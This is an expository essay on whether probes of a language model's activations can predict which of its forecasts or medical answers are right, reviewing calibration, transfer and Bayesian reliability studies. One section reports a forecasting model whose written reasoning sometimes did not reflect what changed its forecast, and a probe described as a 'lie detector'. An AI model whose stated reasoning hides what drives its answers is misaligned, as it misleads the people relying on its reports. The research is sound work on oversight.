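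Assessors have other evidence, such as proofs that parts of the code are correct. Strigini and Povyakalo's *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* combines evidence that software contains no faults with evidence about how often it fails. But a Bayesian calculation normally requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify one in that much detail.

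In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor needs to state only part of a prior, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate meets the engineering target. Many complete priors are consistent with that statement. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system after testing.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In 2013 about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car is at least that safe takes about 275 million miles without a fatality. Suppose instead that before road testing the assessor has confidence θ that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case consistent with this, the car either only just meets that target or is only just more dangerous than a human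 driver. If p is the human rate and ε is the target, the miles required are:

n ≈ ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

The test requires 69 million miles if the assessor starts with 90% confidence, a quarter of the original figure, and 476 million if the assessor starts with 10%. The two methods require the same number of miles when prior confidence is about 49%. Below that, taking the assessor's doubts into account makes the test longer.

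The formula uses odds, as in the forecasting example, so an internal test would fit into it easily. Someone who began with 50% confidence would need 273 million miles. Passing a test with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise that confidence to 67% and cut the requirement to 209 million miles, a 24% reduction, which is the same proportion as 32 outcomes out of 136.

The results are sensitive to which prior beliefs the assessor can justify. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that a system will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor treats all failure rates as equally likely, they need to see 4,602 demands without a failure. Conservative priors that give the same probabilities to three broad ranges of failure rates, but can differ within those ranges,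 require between 39,000 and 47,000. This roughly tenfold difference comes entirely from details of the prior that the assessor may have had no reason to believe.

A single failure can also undo the benefit. Zhao and colleagues find that, with 90% prior confidence and one fatality, showing a rate below about four per billion miles takes 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. No amount of driving without fatalities can justify a claim stricter than the engineering target, because the assessor's prior statement doesn't support anything stricter.

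*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that long failure-free runs can eventually reduce confidence in a system when prior evidence is weak and the tests may not be independent. In the worst case, a very long run is stronger evidence that the tests all resemble one another than that the system is reliable. Similarly, a forecaster's perfect record on 300 questions about the same stable economy might reflect the similarity of the questions more than the forecaster's skill.

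Moving to new conditions can require more testing. Suppose the car has driven its 69 million miles in one city and the company wants to expand to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no more testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles without a fatality. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than the first city required. More driving in the first city can't remove this doubt, which is about how the two cities differ. Someone who trusts a model's five-year forecasts because of its record on short-range questions faces the same kind of doubt, and probably a larger one.

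The type of error matters as well as the number. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines safety monitors that can err by braking unnecessarily or by failing to brake. It shows that when records give only the total number of errors, assessments meant to be cautious can still be dangerously optimistic. A track record that only marks a medical model's judgments as right or wrong has the same weakness, because it doesn't show how often the model called a lethal drug safe.

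All of this depends on where the prior confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on what share of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. This record consists of outcomes too, but they come from other systems, and the assessor doesn't have to wait for them. Even careful assessments can be badly wrong, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. For interpretability tests to play the same role, researchers will need a comparable history of models that passed and then did well.

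Forecasting also has a higher minimum error rate than braking. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to neural networks. It separates the errors that better design and training could remove from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. The Bayes error is above zero whenever the input doesn't determine the answer. An assessor can hope for a nearly perfect network when the input is a clear photograph of a pedestrian, because the Bayes error is close to zero, but it is large for a forecast about a trade agreement five years away. Even a faultless forecaster will therefore make errors.

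### Same input, different futures

A network computes its activations from its weights, its input and, in some systems, random numbers unconnected with future events. Suppose that in January 2027 a model reads everything published about relations between two countries and forecasts whether they will sign a trade agreement. They might sign it in 2030, or a scandal might bring down one of the governments in 2029 and they might never sign. The model reads the same documents in either case, so its activations are identical and a probe gives the same output, say 0.8.

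This doesn't make the probe useless. A barometer reading is also the same whether or not the storm arrives, and people still find barometers useful because low readings have often come before storms. A probe can be well calibrated in the same way. But no improvement in interpretability can take the user beyond what the input and the weights contain. In the language of information theory, for a model with fixed weights:

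I(outcome; activations) ≤ I(outcome; input)

Here I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Looking inside the model can still help, because the activations may hold the information in a much easier form to use. The weights also contain knowledge from the training data that the user may not have.

The argument is more damaging when applied to a whole track record. Two worlds could be identical until 2027 and then diverge. Events that the model puts at 70% might then happen 70% of the time in one world and 60% of the time in the other, perhaps because a war changes how governments behave. The model has the same weights in both worlds, so every test a researcher runs when inspecting it in January 2027 gives the same result in both. The likelihood ratio between the two worlds is therefore exactly 1, and the inspection doesn't reduce the number of outcomes needed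 to tell them apart.

The internal test in the earlier example provided as much evidence as 32 outcomes because it compared different models. Sound and unsound models have different weights, so an inspection can tell them apart. But an inspection can't show which of two possible worlds we are in if the same model would succeed in one and fail in the other. If a user mainly worries that a model learned a bad shortcut, internal evidence might resolve much of that worry. A user who trusts the model but worries that the 2030s will be unlike the past will learn nothing about that from the model's activations.

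### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

In a more general version of this problem, a developer has old cases with known answers and wants to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new cases whose answers are unknown. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that for an arbitrary classifier this is possible only if the available information determines how inputs relate to answers in the new cases. Even complete knowledge of the old cases and the new inputs isn't enough without an assumption about how the new cases differ from the old ones.

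Here is an invented example with a probe. A model predicts that an event will happen when the probe's reading is high and that it won't when the reading is low. On 100 resolved questions, the results were:

| Probe reading | Event happened | Event didn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| High | 45 | 15 |
| Low | 5 | 35 |

The model was right 80 times. The user now has 100 unresolved questions, 36 with high readings and 64 with low ones, and wants to estimate how many the model will get right.

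Each reading may mean the same as before, so that 75% of events with high readings happen and 87.5% of those with low readings don't. The model will then get 27 + 56 = 83 right. Statisticians call this assumption covariate shift. This estimate also requires the new inputs to fall within the range of the old ones, because a user can't know what a reading means for a new kind of question.

Another possibility, called label shift, is that events now happen less often but the readings relate to outcomes as before. In the resolved set, readings were high for 90% of the events that happened and 30% of those that didn't. If 10 of the 100 new events happen, those rates give 9 + 27 = 36 high readings, which matches what the user sees. The model will then get 9 + 63 = 72 right.

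The two assumptions fit all the data equally well but lead to different answers. Garg and colleagues construct a similar case and conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of change. Using the model's activations instead of its input doesn't help, because the missing information is how either one relates to the outcomes.

Some methods work well in practice. Garg and colleagues propose one that uses a score for the model's confidence. If the model was right on 80% of the old cases, the user finds the threshold that 80% of the old scores exceed. The share of new scores above that threshold is the estimated accuracy on the new cases. Across a range of image and language datasets, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. A user could try the same procedure with a probe's scores.

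These results are encouraging, but many of the tests involved changes that didn't affect the right answers, such as blurring a photograph of a dog. In forecasting, however, the relationship between evidence and outcome can change. A central bank's promise to cut rates might be a reliable signal for ten years and then stop being one when a new governor takes over.

A user can make a weaker assumption and get a less precise answer. In the invented example, suppose the user believes that the accuracy associated with each reading has changed by at most five percentage points. Then the model's expected accuracy on the new questions is between 78% and 88%. This is probably the most practical way to use internal evidence when outcomes are missing, because the user has to state how much change the estimate allows for. The five-point limit has to come from knowledge of the world, such as how much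 similar relationships have changed in the past.

Outcomes from the new questions would test the assumption directly. Telling 83% accuracy from 72% takes about 100 outcomes, by the same calculation that gave 172 forecasts. If the user makes five-year forecasts on these questions in 2027, the outcomes will be available in 2032.

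## Can a model's activations show which of its forecasts will come true?

The most direct test so far is a July 2026 study by Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, and Eternis, which builds AI forecasters. In the study, Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict which of a model's forecasts about the news would turn out right. Their main probe gave better calibrated probabilities than the model stated in its text, but it was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones.

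### The forecaster and its questions

Eternis built Eternis-Forecaster 8B by training Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights, to answer forecasting questions. Most questions come with passages from five news articles. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a short answer and a probability that the answer is right.

The questions come from OpenForesight, a dataset described in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used language models to turn news reports into questions and filter out the bad ones. For example, a report that Ukraine's parliament had confirmed a prime minister became a question about who would be confirmed by July 17th 2025. About 248,000 articles yielded 745,000 candidate questions, and 52,183 of them went into the training set. At one stage more than 40% of the questions contained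 their own answer, so the researchers rewrote or removed them. The test set has 302 questions that resolved between May and August 2025. The articles supplied with each question were published at least a month before it resolved.

These are therefore forecasts about a month ahead, and some require hardly any prediction. For example, one test question asks which stadium will host the second leg of a football tie between Rangers and Club Brugge. Anyone who knows where Club Brugge plays its home games could answer it.

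Eternis-Forecaster was right about 37% of the time, but the probabilities it stated averaged about 50%. Its accuracy was 86% to 94% when the articles mentioned the right answer and 26% to 33% when they didn't. These figures imply that the articles contained the answer to about one question in eight. A score that only flagged those questions would have an AUROC of about 0.64, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting that the articles contained the answer.

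### How the probe reads a forecast

Each of the model's 36 layers produces a list of 4,096 activations for every token (a word or word fragment) in the text. The articles and instructions alone usually contain about 2,900 tokens, so a probe has to pool (combine) the lists into one summary of fixed size.

The simplest way to combine the activations from a text's words is to average them. Attention pooling takes a weighted average, and the probe learns how much weight to give each part of the text. Covariance pooling, which Sarfati and colleagues chose for their main probe, also captures how activations vary together. Suppose two texts each have two words, with two activations per word. The activations are (2, 2) and (0, 0) in the first text, and (2, 0) and (0, 2) in the second. Both texts average to (1, 1), so averaging can't tell them apart. Multiplying the two activations at each word and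 then averaging the products gives 2 for the first text and 0 for the second.

For the full model, the calculation is:

(1/N) (XL)ᵀ(XR)

X is a table of activations with one row for each of the N fragments. The probe learns two tables, L and R, that each compress a row from 4,096 numbers to 64. It then uses learned weights to convert the resulting 64 × 64 table into a probability.

To train the probes, Sarfati and colleagues had the model make one forecast for each training question, and another language model marked it right or wrong against the known answer. They set aside a tenth of the questions to decide when to stop training, which left about 47,000 outcomes to train on. Eternis had already trained the forecasting model on the same questions.

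They trained 756 probes, using three pooling methods at every layer and at seven points in the text, and chose a covariance probe at layer 21, read at the end of the model's reasoning. They seem to have chosen it using its scores on the test questions, which would slightly inflate its results.

### Better probabilities but similar ranking

Sarfati and colleagues tested this probe on ten forecasts for each of the 302 questions. They also trained probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, which they hadn't trained to forecast. They chose the probes for these two models using a separate set of questions.

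| Model | ECE, probe | ECE, verbalized | AUROC, probe | AUROC, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

Eternis-Forecaster's stated probabilities were nearly right below 50% and much too high above it. Forecasts with a stated probability of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right only 44% of the time. The probe's scores had no such pattern. Even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.06 on so few questions, depending on how similar the ten forecasts for each question were. The probe may therefore be almost perfectly calibrated on this test set, though the size of its advantage over the stated probabilities is uncertain.

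Calibration got worse on other questions. On sports questions from Sky Sports, the probe's ECE was 0.064, against 0.089 for the stated probabilities. On later questions from Al Jazeera's coverage, it was 0.140 against 0.178. The probe was still better calibrated than the stated probabilities, but its calibration on the Al Jazeera questions was worse than theirs had been on the original test. Chandak and colleagues had already drawn some of the original test questions from Al Jazeera, so the choice of outlet probably doesn't explain the decline. The later dates may explain it, or the lack of news articles in one of the two Al Jazeera sets.

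The GLM probes also ranked forecasts better than the models' stated probabilities did, but the models often drafted an answer or a probability in the middle of their reasoning, and the probes could pick this up. Sarfati and colleagues repeated the comparison without forecasts that contained such drafts. For GLM-4.5-Air, 1,747 forecasts remained, and the probe's AUROC was 0.110 higher than that of the stated probabilities (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 remained, and the probe's lead of 0.055 could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.111).

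All three probes had similar AUROCs, but the models differed more in how well their stated probabilities ranked forecasts. One plausible explanation is that Eternis's training improved its model's stated probabilities by drawing on information that the GLM models also contain but that their stated probabilities don't reflect. The comparison is loose, because the GLM models received more relevant articles.

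### What calibration is worth without better ranking

Suppose an importer can pay £60 for a contract that returns £100 if a forecast comes true. If Eternis-Forecaster states a probability of 75%, the importer would expect an average profit of £15. But such forecasts came true only 44% of the time, so the importer would lose £16 on average. A calibrated probability would prevent this mistake. Calibration would be much less useful to someone who can act on only the 50 most promising of 200 forecasts, because the probe and the stated probabilities rank forecasts about equally well.

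A standard formula divides the Brier score in a way that separates these two benefits. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) applies it to language models' forecasts on questions from a prediction market:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability here is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events with different chances of happening. Uncertainty depends only on how often the outcome occurs. When a model is right 37% of the time, uncertainty is 0.37 × 0.63, or about 0.233.

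Eternis-Forecaster's stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.190. An ECE of 0.093 means the reliability term is at least 0.093², or about 0.009, and it is larger here because the errors were concentrated in some of the forecasts. Perfect calibration would therefore reduce the Brier score to about 0.18 or a little less. That improvement is worthwhile, and it is about the size of the difference between forecasters that took 785 shared questions to detect. The model would need better resolution to score much lower, and the probe's AUROC on this test gives no evidence of that.

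### Recalibrated confidence as the fair comparison

The probe learned from about 47,000 outcomes, while the stated probabilities had no further adjustment. A fairer test would use the same outcomes to correct the stated probabilities. One common method is Platt scaling:

new probability = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

Here logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)], and σ is its inverse. The user chooses a and b to fit past outcomes. If a is positive, the correction keeps the forecasts in the same order. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the fitted a was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task tested.

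Platt scaling might not suit Eternis-Forecaster. A curve that correctly lowered 93% to 70% and 75% to 44% would also lower 50% to about 26%, although the model was nearly calibrated below 50%. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it fits a series of steps that can only go up, so it could lower the high probabilities and leave the low ones alone. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found isotonic regression unstable on small samples, but that shouldn't be a problem with 47,000 outcomes.

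Sarfati and colleagues didn't include this comparison for their forecasts. For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe and the stated probabilities had almost the same AUROC, so recalibration would probably close most of the gap. It wouldn't close the gap for GLM-4.5-Air, because recalibration can't make up for worse ranking.

They did make the comparison for competition mathematics, with 580 answers to 145 problems. For a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to state calibrated confidence, the probe ranked the model's answers better than any method that used only the output, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865. But recalibrated verbalized confidence had a slightly lower ECE, at 0.125 against 0.143. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe did better on both measures, with an ECE of 0.083 against 0.270 for the best alternative.

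Studies of questions with known answers often compare probes with a model's unadjusted confidence. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes consistently did better in three domains. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used six models' activations to tell right answers from wrong ones about 75% of the time. But asking a model sometimes works just as well, even without recalibration. On trivia questions, LLaMA 3 8B's confidence in its own answers identified the right ones with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for the best classifier that used its internals.

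Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, provide the fairest comparison of probes with models' stated probabilities. They tested three models on seven sets of questions about facts, mathematics and exam subjects, and used the same training answers to fit the probes and recalibrate the stated probabilities. They sampled 100 answers to each question and compared each method's estimate with the share that were right. The probe had the lower squared error in 12 of the 21 pairings of model and question set, the recalibrated probabilities did in eight, and the two methods tied in one.

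The result depended heavily on the model. The probe did better in all seven comparisons for Olmo-3-7B and in none for gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B, the model that Eternis started from, the average error was 0.238 for raw verbalized confidence, 0.099 after recalibration and 0.078 for the probe. Recalibration therefore closed 87% of the gap between raw confidence and the probe, though the probe still did better on five of the seven sets. The models had to state their confidence before answering, which may have disadvantaged verbalized confidence.

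The method that looks best can also depend on whether a study reports ECE or the Brier score. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), four signals based on the model's output had an ECE of 0.016 to 0.037 after Platt scaling, while two recalibrated probes had 0.039 and 0.072. One of the probes still had the best Brier score.

Training on outcomes can improve forecasts in ways that recalibration can't. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), recalibration removed most of the excess Brier score of four models that had no task-specific training. A classifier trained for the task still had the lowest Brier score after recalibration, at 0.171 compared with 0.200 for Claude Opus 5.

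### Outcomes moved to an earlier stage

Fitting a recalibration curve requires outcomes, as does training a probe. Developers can also use outcomes to train the forecaster itself to state better probabilities. Chandak and colleagues found that adding a reward based on the Brier score improved both accuracy and calibration.

Sarfati and colleagues used outcomes from questions that resolved by April 2025 to judge forecasts about the following summer, so they haven't shown that a model's internals can replace outcomes. The probe is still useful because, once trained, it immediately gives a user a calibrated probability for a new forecast. But recalibrated confidence could provide the same benefit, possibly with far fewer outcomes. A hundred resolved forecasts at about 75% would be enough to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, how often such forecasts come true.

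Recalibrating without outcomes is risky. Some researchers assume that language models' forecasts are too close to 50%, and use a fixed formula to push them towards 0% or 100%. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), this slightly worsened the Brier score, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The same formula would do more harm to Eternis-Forecaster's high probabilities, which are already too extreme.

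Old outcomes help only if the model keeps making the same kind of error. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of a model that is overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a source of economic data. Applying the same correction to both would make some of the forecasts worse. Probes can fail even more badly. Yang and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-8B's answers to mathematics problems and applied it to hard factual questions. Its squared error was 0.857, while picking probabilities at random would have given 0.311. The probe had learned from problems that the model usually solved, but the model got only about 3% of the factual questions right.

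### Checking whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Someone who can't wait for an outcome may read the model's reasoning and judge whether it makes sense. This is useful only if the reasoning reflects what produced the forecast. To test this, Sarfati and colleagues took 354 questions and removed one news article at a time. They compared the average of three stated probabilities before and after each removal, and measured how much the written reasoning changed beyond its normal variation.

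The forecast moved by more than five percentage points in 460 of the 1,303 removals. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning didn't change. Overall, the change in the reasoning had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the change in the forecast.

The 23% figure may be too high. A model's stated probability varies from one attempt to the next even when the articles are the same. If that variation had a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, chance alone would move the three-attempt average by more than five points about as often as it moved in the experiment. In some of the 107 cases, then, the article may have had no effect, and the reasoning would have had no cause to change.

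In a second test, the researchers added a misleading article to each of 489 questions. The model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it in 81% of cases. It mentioned the article but resisted it in about 15%, and adopted it without mentioning it in only 2.5%. The model's reasoning therefore usually showed the article's influence, but that didn't make the forecasts any more reliable. A careful reader could notice that a forecast depended on a dubious source, but would need another way to find out that the source was wrong.

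Across the two tests, a probe's output also moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases. In the 107 cases where the forecast changed but the reasoning didn't, the figure was 79%. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector, which is too strong. It showed that the model's estimate had changed, but not which article was responsible. The researchers knew which article mattered because they had removed it, and anyone who can rerun the model can do the same without looking inside it. The probe is more useful when rerunning the model many times would be impractical, or to flag forecasts that need a closer look.

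### Answers the model had before it reasoned

If the model's activations contained correct forecasts that its answers did not, probes might recover them. Sarfati and colleagues looked for such forecasts in a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, by comparing its usual answers with those it gave when made to answer without reasoning first.

The model's immediate answer matched its answer after reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and its stated confidence was nearly the same with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points and corrected wrong immediate answers 4% of the time. The right answer was usually also missing from the other answers to which the model gave some probability. The researchers conclude that most of these errors came from a lack of knowledge.

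Studies of established facts have found more hidden knowledge. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes work by Gekhman and colleagues in which models often encoded a correct fact internally but failed to state it. This difference isn't surprising, because training data may repeat an established fact many times, such as the capital of a small country, but can't record the outcome of a future event, such as who becomes the next prime minister.

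Even so, the model's uncertainty before reasoning helped predict whether it would be right. The model was right about 56% of the time when nearly all the probability was on one answer, compared with about 13% when the probability was spread over many answers. The researchers used this to decide when the model could skip its reasoning, which cut the text it generated by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy. The method is a baseline that uses only the model's outputs and doesn't require a probe.

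Much of what the probes detect may be how hard a question is. On Eternis-Forecaster 8B, probes that read only the prompt, before any reasoning, had an AUROC of about 0.76. In *No Answer Needed*, probes that read only the question predicted whether a model would answer it correctly better than verbalized confidence did, though they were less successful with mathematics. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested directly whether difficulty explains such results. Early in a model's reasoning, activations added little once the comparison accounted for difficulty, though they could still help separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

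A good measure of difficulty would help a user decide which forecasts to ignore. It would help less with choosing between forecasts on two equally hard questions, such as whether one pair of countries will sign a trade agreement and whether another pair will.

### Replications and longer horizons

Goodfire and Eternis both have a commercial interest in these results. Goodfire's platform, Silico, ran the experiments autonomously with human feedback, and the researchers say they reviewed all the designs and findings. F4 Fund's *Eternis AI is focused on building frontier systems for forecasting and decision-making* describes Eternis's products as tools to help people make decisions. However, Sarfati and colleagues do report several results that don't favour probes, including the equal AUROCs and the mathematics test where recalibrated confidence had the lower ECE.

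Nobody appears to have replicated the study by Sarfati and colleagues yet. In late August 2026, its discussion page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share papers and models, had no replications or critiques. An independent team could check the main result fairly easily because the OpenForesight questions are public. The most useful addition would be a comparison with recalibrated confidence on the same forecasts.

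Other researchers have used models' internals to make forecasts, but not to find out which long-range forecasts will come true. *Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) predicted voters' preferences in six national elections from the activations of seven models, which sometimes worked better than using the models' answers. *Forecasting Emerges from Auto-Regressive Pretraining* extracted forecasts of numerical series from a small model's activations. Chandak and colleagues examined forecasts of events up to 2028, but could only check whether they were consistent with one another.

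Researchers could run a longer test now by using old models. They could take open models released in 2023, train a probe on questions that resolved within a few months of each model's release, and test it on questions about 2026 that have since resolved, about three years after release. These models would be much weaker forecasters than today's, so the results might not carry over, but they would give some evidence of whether a probe trained on short-range questions stays calibrated on longer-range ones.

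## Do signals learned from answered medical questions carry over to new ones?

A probe learns from questions with known answers, so it can help with unanswered ones only if it transfers, meaning it still works on questions unlike the ones it was trained on. The probe on news forecasts gave some reason for doubt, because its calibration got worse on later questions even though they were still about the news.

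Medicine is a good field for studying transfer because exams supply thousands of questions with agreed answers. Researchers can train a probe on one kind of question, test it on another and score the results immediately. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the wording or the branch of medicine, to find out what makes a probe fail.

### The same exam questions in four writing styles

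In September 2026, researchers at Amsterdam UMC, a university hospital, published a study of this sort, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026). They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each question separately with its right answer and with one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then produced 4,000 versions by rewriting every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, a doctor's shorthand and casual internet language. For example, a textbook question about the usual cause of right-sided heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in shorthand.

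The researchers showed each version to four open models with 2 to 8 billion weights and asked whether the answer was medically correct. They recorded each model's activations at the end of the question, before it replied. They trained a probe for each model on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested it on the other 100.

On new questions in the textbook style, the probes' average AUROC was 0.775, ranging from 0.733 for the smallest model to 0.802 for Llama 3 8B. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probes classified about 70% of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the labels before training, the AUROC fell to about 0.49, so the probes had learned something related to correctness.

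The researchers then changed the questions in three ways. They changed the specialty by training probes on seven branches of medicine and testing them on eight others. They changed the style by using the other three versions of the 100 test questions. They changed the exam by using MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian entrance exams, and the medical questions in MMLU.

| Test questions | Average AUROC | Loss | Outcomes needed instead of 200 |
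|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, textbook style | 0.775 | – | 156 |
| MedQA, new specialties | 0.753 | 0.03 | 162 |
| MedQA, new writing styles | 0.685 | 0.095 | 179 |
| MMLU-medical | 0.65 | 0.12 | 186 |
| MedMCQA | 0.561 | 0.21 | 198 |

The losses don't exactly match the gaps between rows because the starting point varied slightly from test to test. The last column is calculated with the earlier formula for combining a few resolved predictions with many unresolved ones, assuming half the answers are right. The probe would save 44 of 200 outcomes on MedQA questions in the familiar style, and two on MedMCQA.

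The specialty result is encouraging because the facts a doctor needs in nephrology are very different from those in neurology. Performance still varied by specialty, with average AUROCs ranging from 0.71 in rheumatology to 0.86 in nephrology, which has a more distinctive vocabulary.

The probe's performance fell by 0.047 when questions were rewritten in the patient's words, by 0.079 in casual language and by 0.144 in shorthand. The average drop was similar, at 0.079, when a Gemini model did the rewriting. The researchers also tested the probes on 84 real questions posted on Reddit. The probes for the two larger models had AUROCs of 0.695 and 0.680, and those for the two smaller models had AUROCs of 0.606 and 0.542.

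The average loss of 0.095 is optimistic for someone who has no answers in the new style, because Mishra and colleagues used the test answers to find the layer of the model where the probe did best for each style. When they chose the layer using only textbook questions, the loss was 0.16, which is more than the loss on MMLU-medical, where they also fixed the layer in advance. A simpler probe, which uses only the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, lost 0.075 at the layer chosen on textbook questions. So the main probe's larger loss may partly reflect how closely it fitted its training data.

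### Why the probe failed on one exam

MedMCQA's questions are much shorter than MedQA's, which usually describe a patient at some length. To test whether this explained the failure, Mishra and colleagues had Claude expand 100 MedMCQA questions into patient stories without changing the answers. For example, a brief question about a bite mark on a forearm became a story about a 28-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department after a fight. The average question grew from 14 words to 58, but the AUROC barely changed, from 0.561 to 0.559. Question format therefore doesn't seem to be the cause, although a test of 100 questions can't rule out a small effect.

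The researchers also argue that changes of topic and style can't explain the failure, because even a pessimistic sum of those losses is 0.149, well short of 0.21. This argument is weaker than the format test, because with the layer chosen in advance, the style loss of 0.16 and the specialty loss of 0.03 add up to 0.19, which is close to 0.21. They favour the explanation that MedMCQA's wrong answers are written differently, perhaps in a way that makes them more tempting.

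Another possible explanation is that the probe partly learned how Claude writes. When Claude rewrote both the questions and the answers of 100 MedMCQA items, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.727, close to the original result on MedQA. Claude tended to make right answers longer than wrong ones. Counting words alone gave an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten questions, but only 0.52 on the original MedQA and MedMCQA wording.

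Mishra and colleagues therefore trained and tested probes on MedQA's original wording and got an average AUROC of 0.653, which is well above chance, so length can't be the whole explanation. They conclude that length doesn't affect their comparisons, but this is doubtful because the MedMCQA test used original wording and the MMLU test seems to have done so too. Compared with 0.653, the probe's AUROC was no lower on MMLU-medical and about 0.09 lower on MedMCQA. If this is the better comparison, the signal transfers more reliably than the main results suggest, but it was weaker to begin with. An AUROC of 0.653 would save only about 14 outcomes out of 200.

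### Asking the model directly

A user might get the same information from the model's reply. The strongest output-only baseline in the Amsterdam study compares the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether an answer is correct:

P(True) = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

Averaged over the four styles, the probe's AUROC was higher than P(True)'s by 0.05 and 0.04 for the two smaller models. For the two larger models, the difference was at most 0.01. P(True)'s AUROC also fell less when the style changed, by 0.063 compared with 0.095 for the probe. The researchers point out that the probe works before the model generates an answer, but this saves very little computation because P(True) needs only the probabilities for the first word. The probe clearly beat two other methods that use only the model's output. One measures how uncertain the model is about each word, and the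 other measures how often its answers agree.

The probes' scores were also poor as probabilities. Their average ECE was 0.341, and Platt scaling, the correction described earlier, reduced it to 0.135. Each final test had only about 100 answers, so even a perfectly calibrated score could easily have had an ECE of 0.08 to 0.10. The corrected scores may be better calibrated than 0.135 suggests.

The uncorrected scores shifted a lot between styles. For Llama 3 8B, the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' words, 1.00 for shorthand and 0.04 for casual language. A hospital that set its cutoff at 0.64 using textbook questions would reject many right answers to casual ones, even though the probe still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well. To find the new cutoff, the hospital would need casual questions with known answers.

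### The dispute over a general truth direction

These results are relevant to an older dispute about whether models have a truth direction that works for any subject. If they do, a developer could find it using settled facts and apply it to open questions.

Early results were promising. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about several subjects and found that the probes could also classify statements about another subject. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separate along a straight line in a model's activations, and that moving the activations along that line affected what the model did. Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction without using any answers, by searching for one that gave opposite scores to the two statements in each contradictory pair. This is only a consistency check, however, and some other difference between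 the statements could pass it.

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and found that accuracy dropped by roughly 20% when they added the word "not" to the statements. Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred only between tasks that required similar skills.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that probes fail on negated statements because the models are weak, not because the probes are flawed. They trained probes on positive statements about six topics, such as cities and inventors, and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four with Llama 3.1 8B and on all six with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the most capable model in the study. However, the researchers set a low standard for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level.

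Their probes also carried over from simple statements to exam and trivia questions. On the exam questions, probes trained on simple statements generally did better than those trained on other questions from the same exam set. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B answered each trivia question 20 times, and a probe rejected the answers it scored below 50%. This raised the share of right answers from 55.29% to 64.06%. Since the probe kept about 80% of the answers, it must have removed about 35% of the wrong ones and 7% of the right ones.

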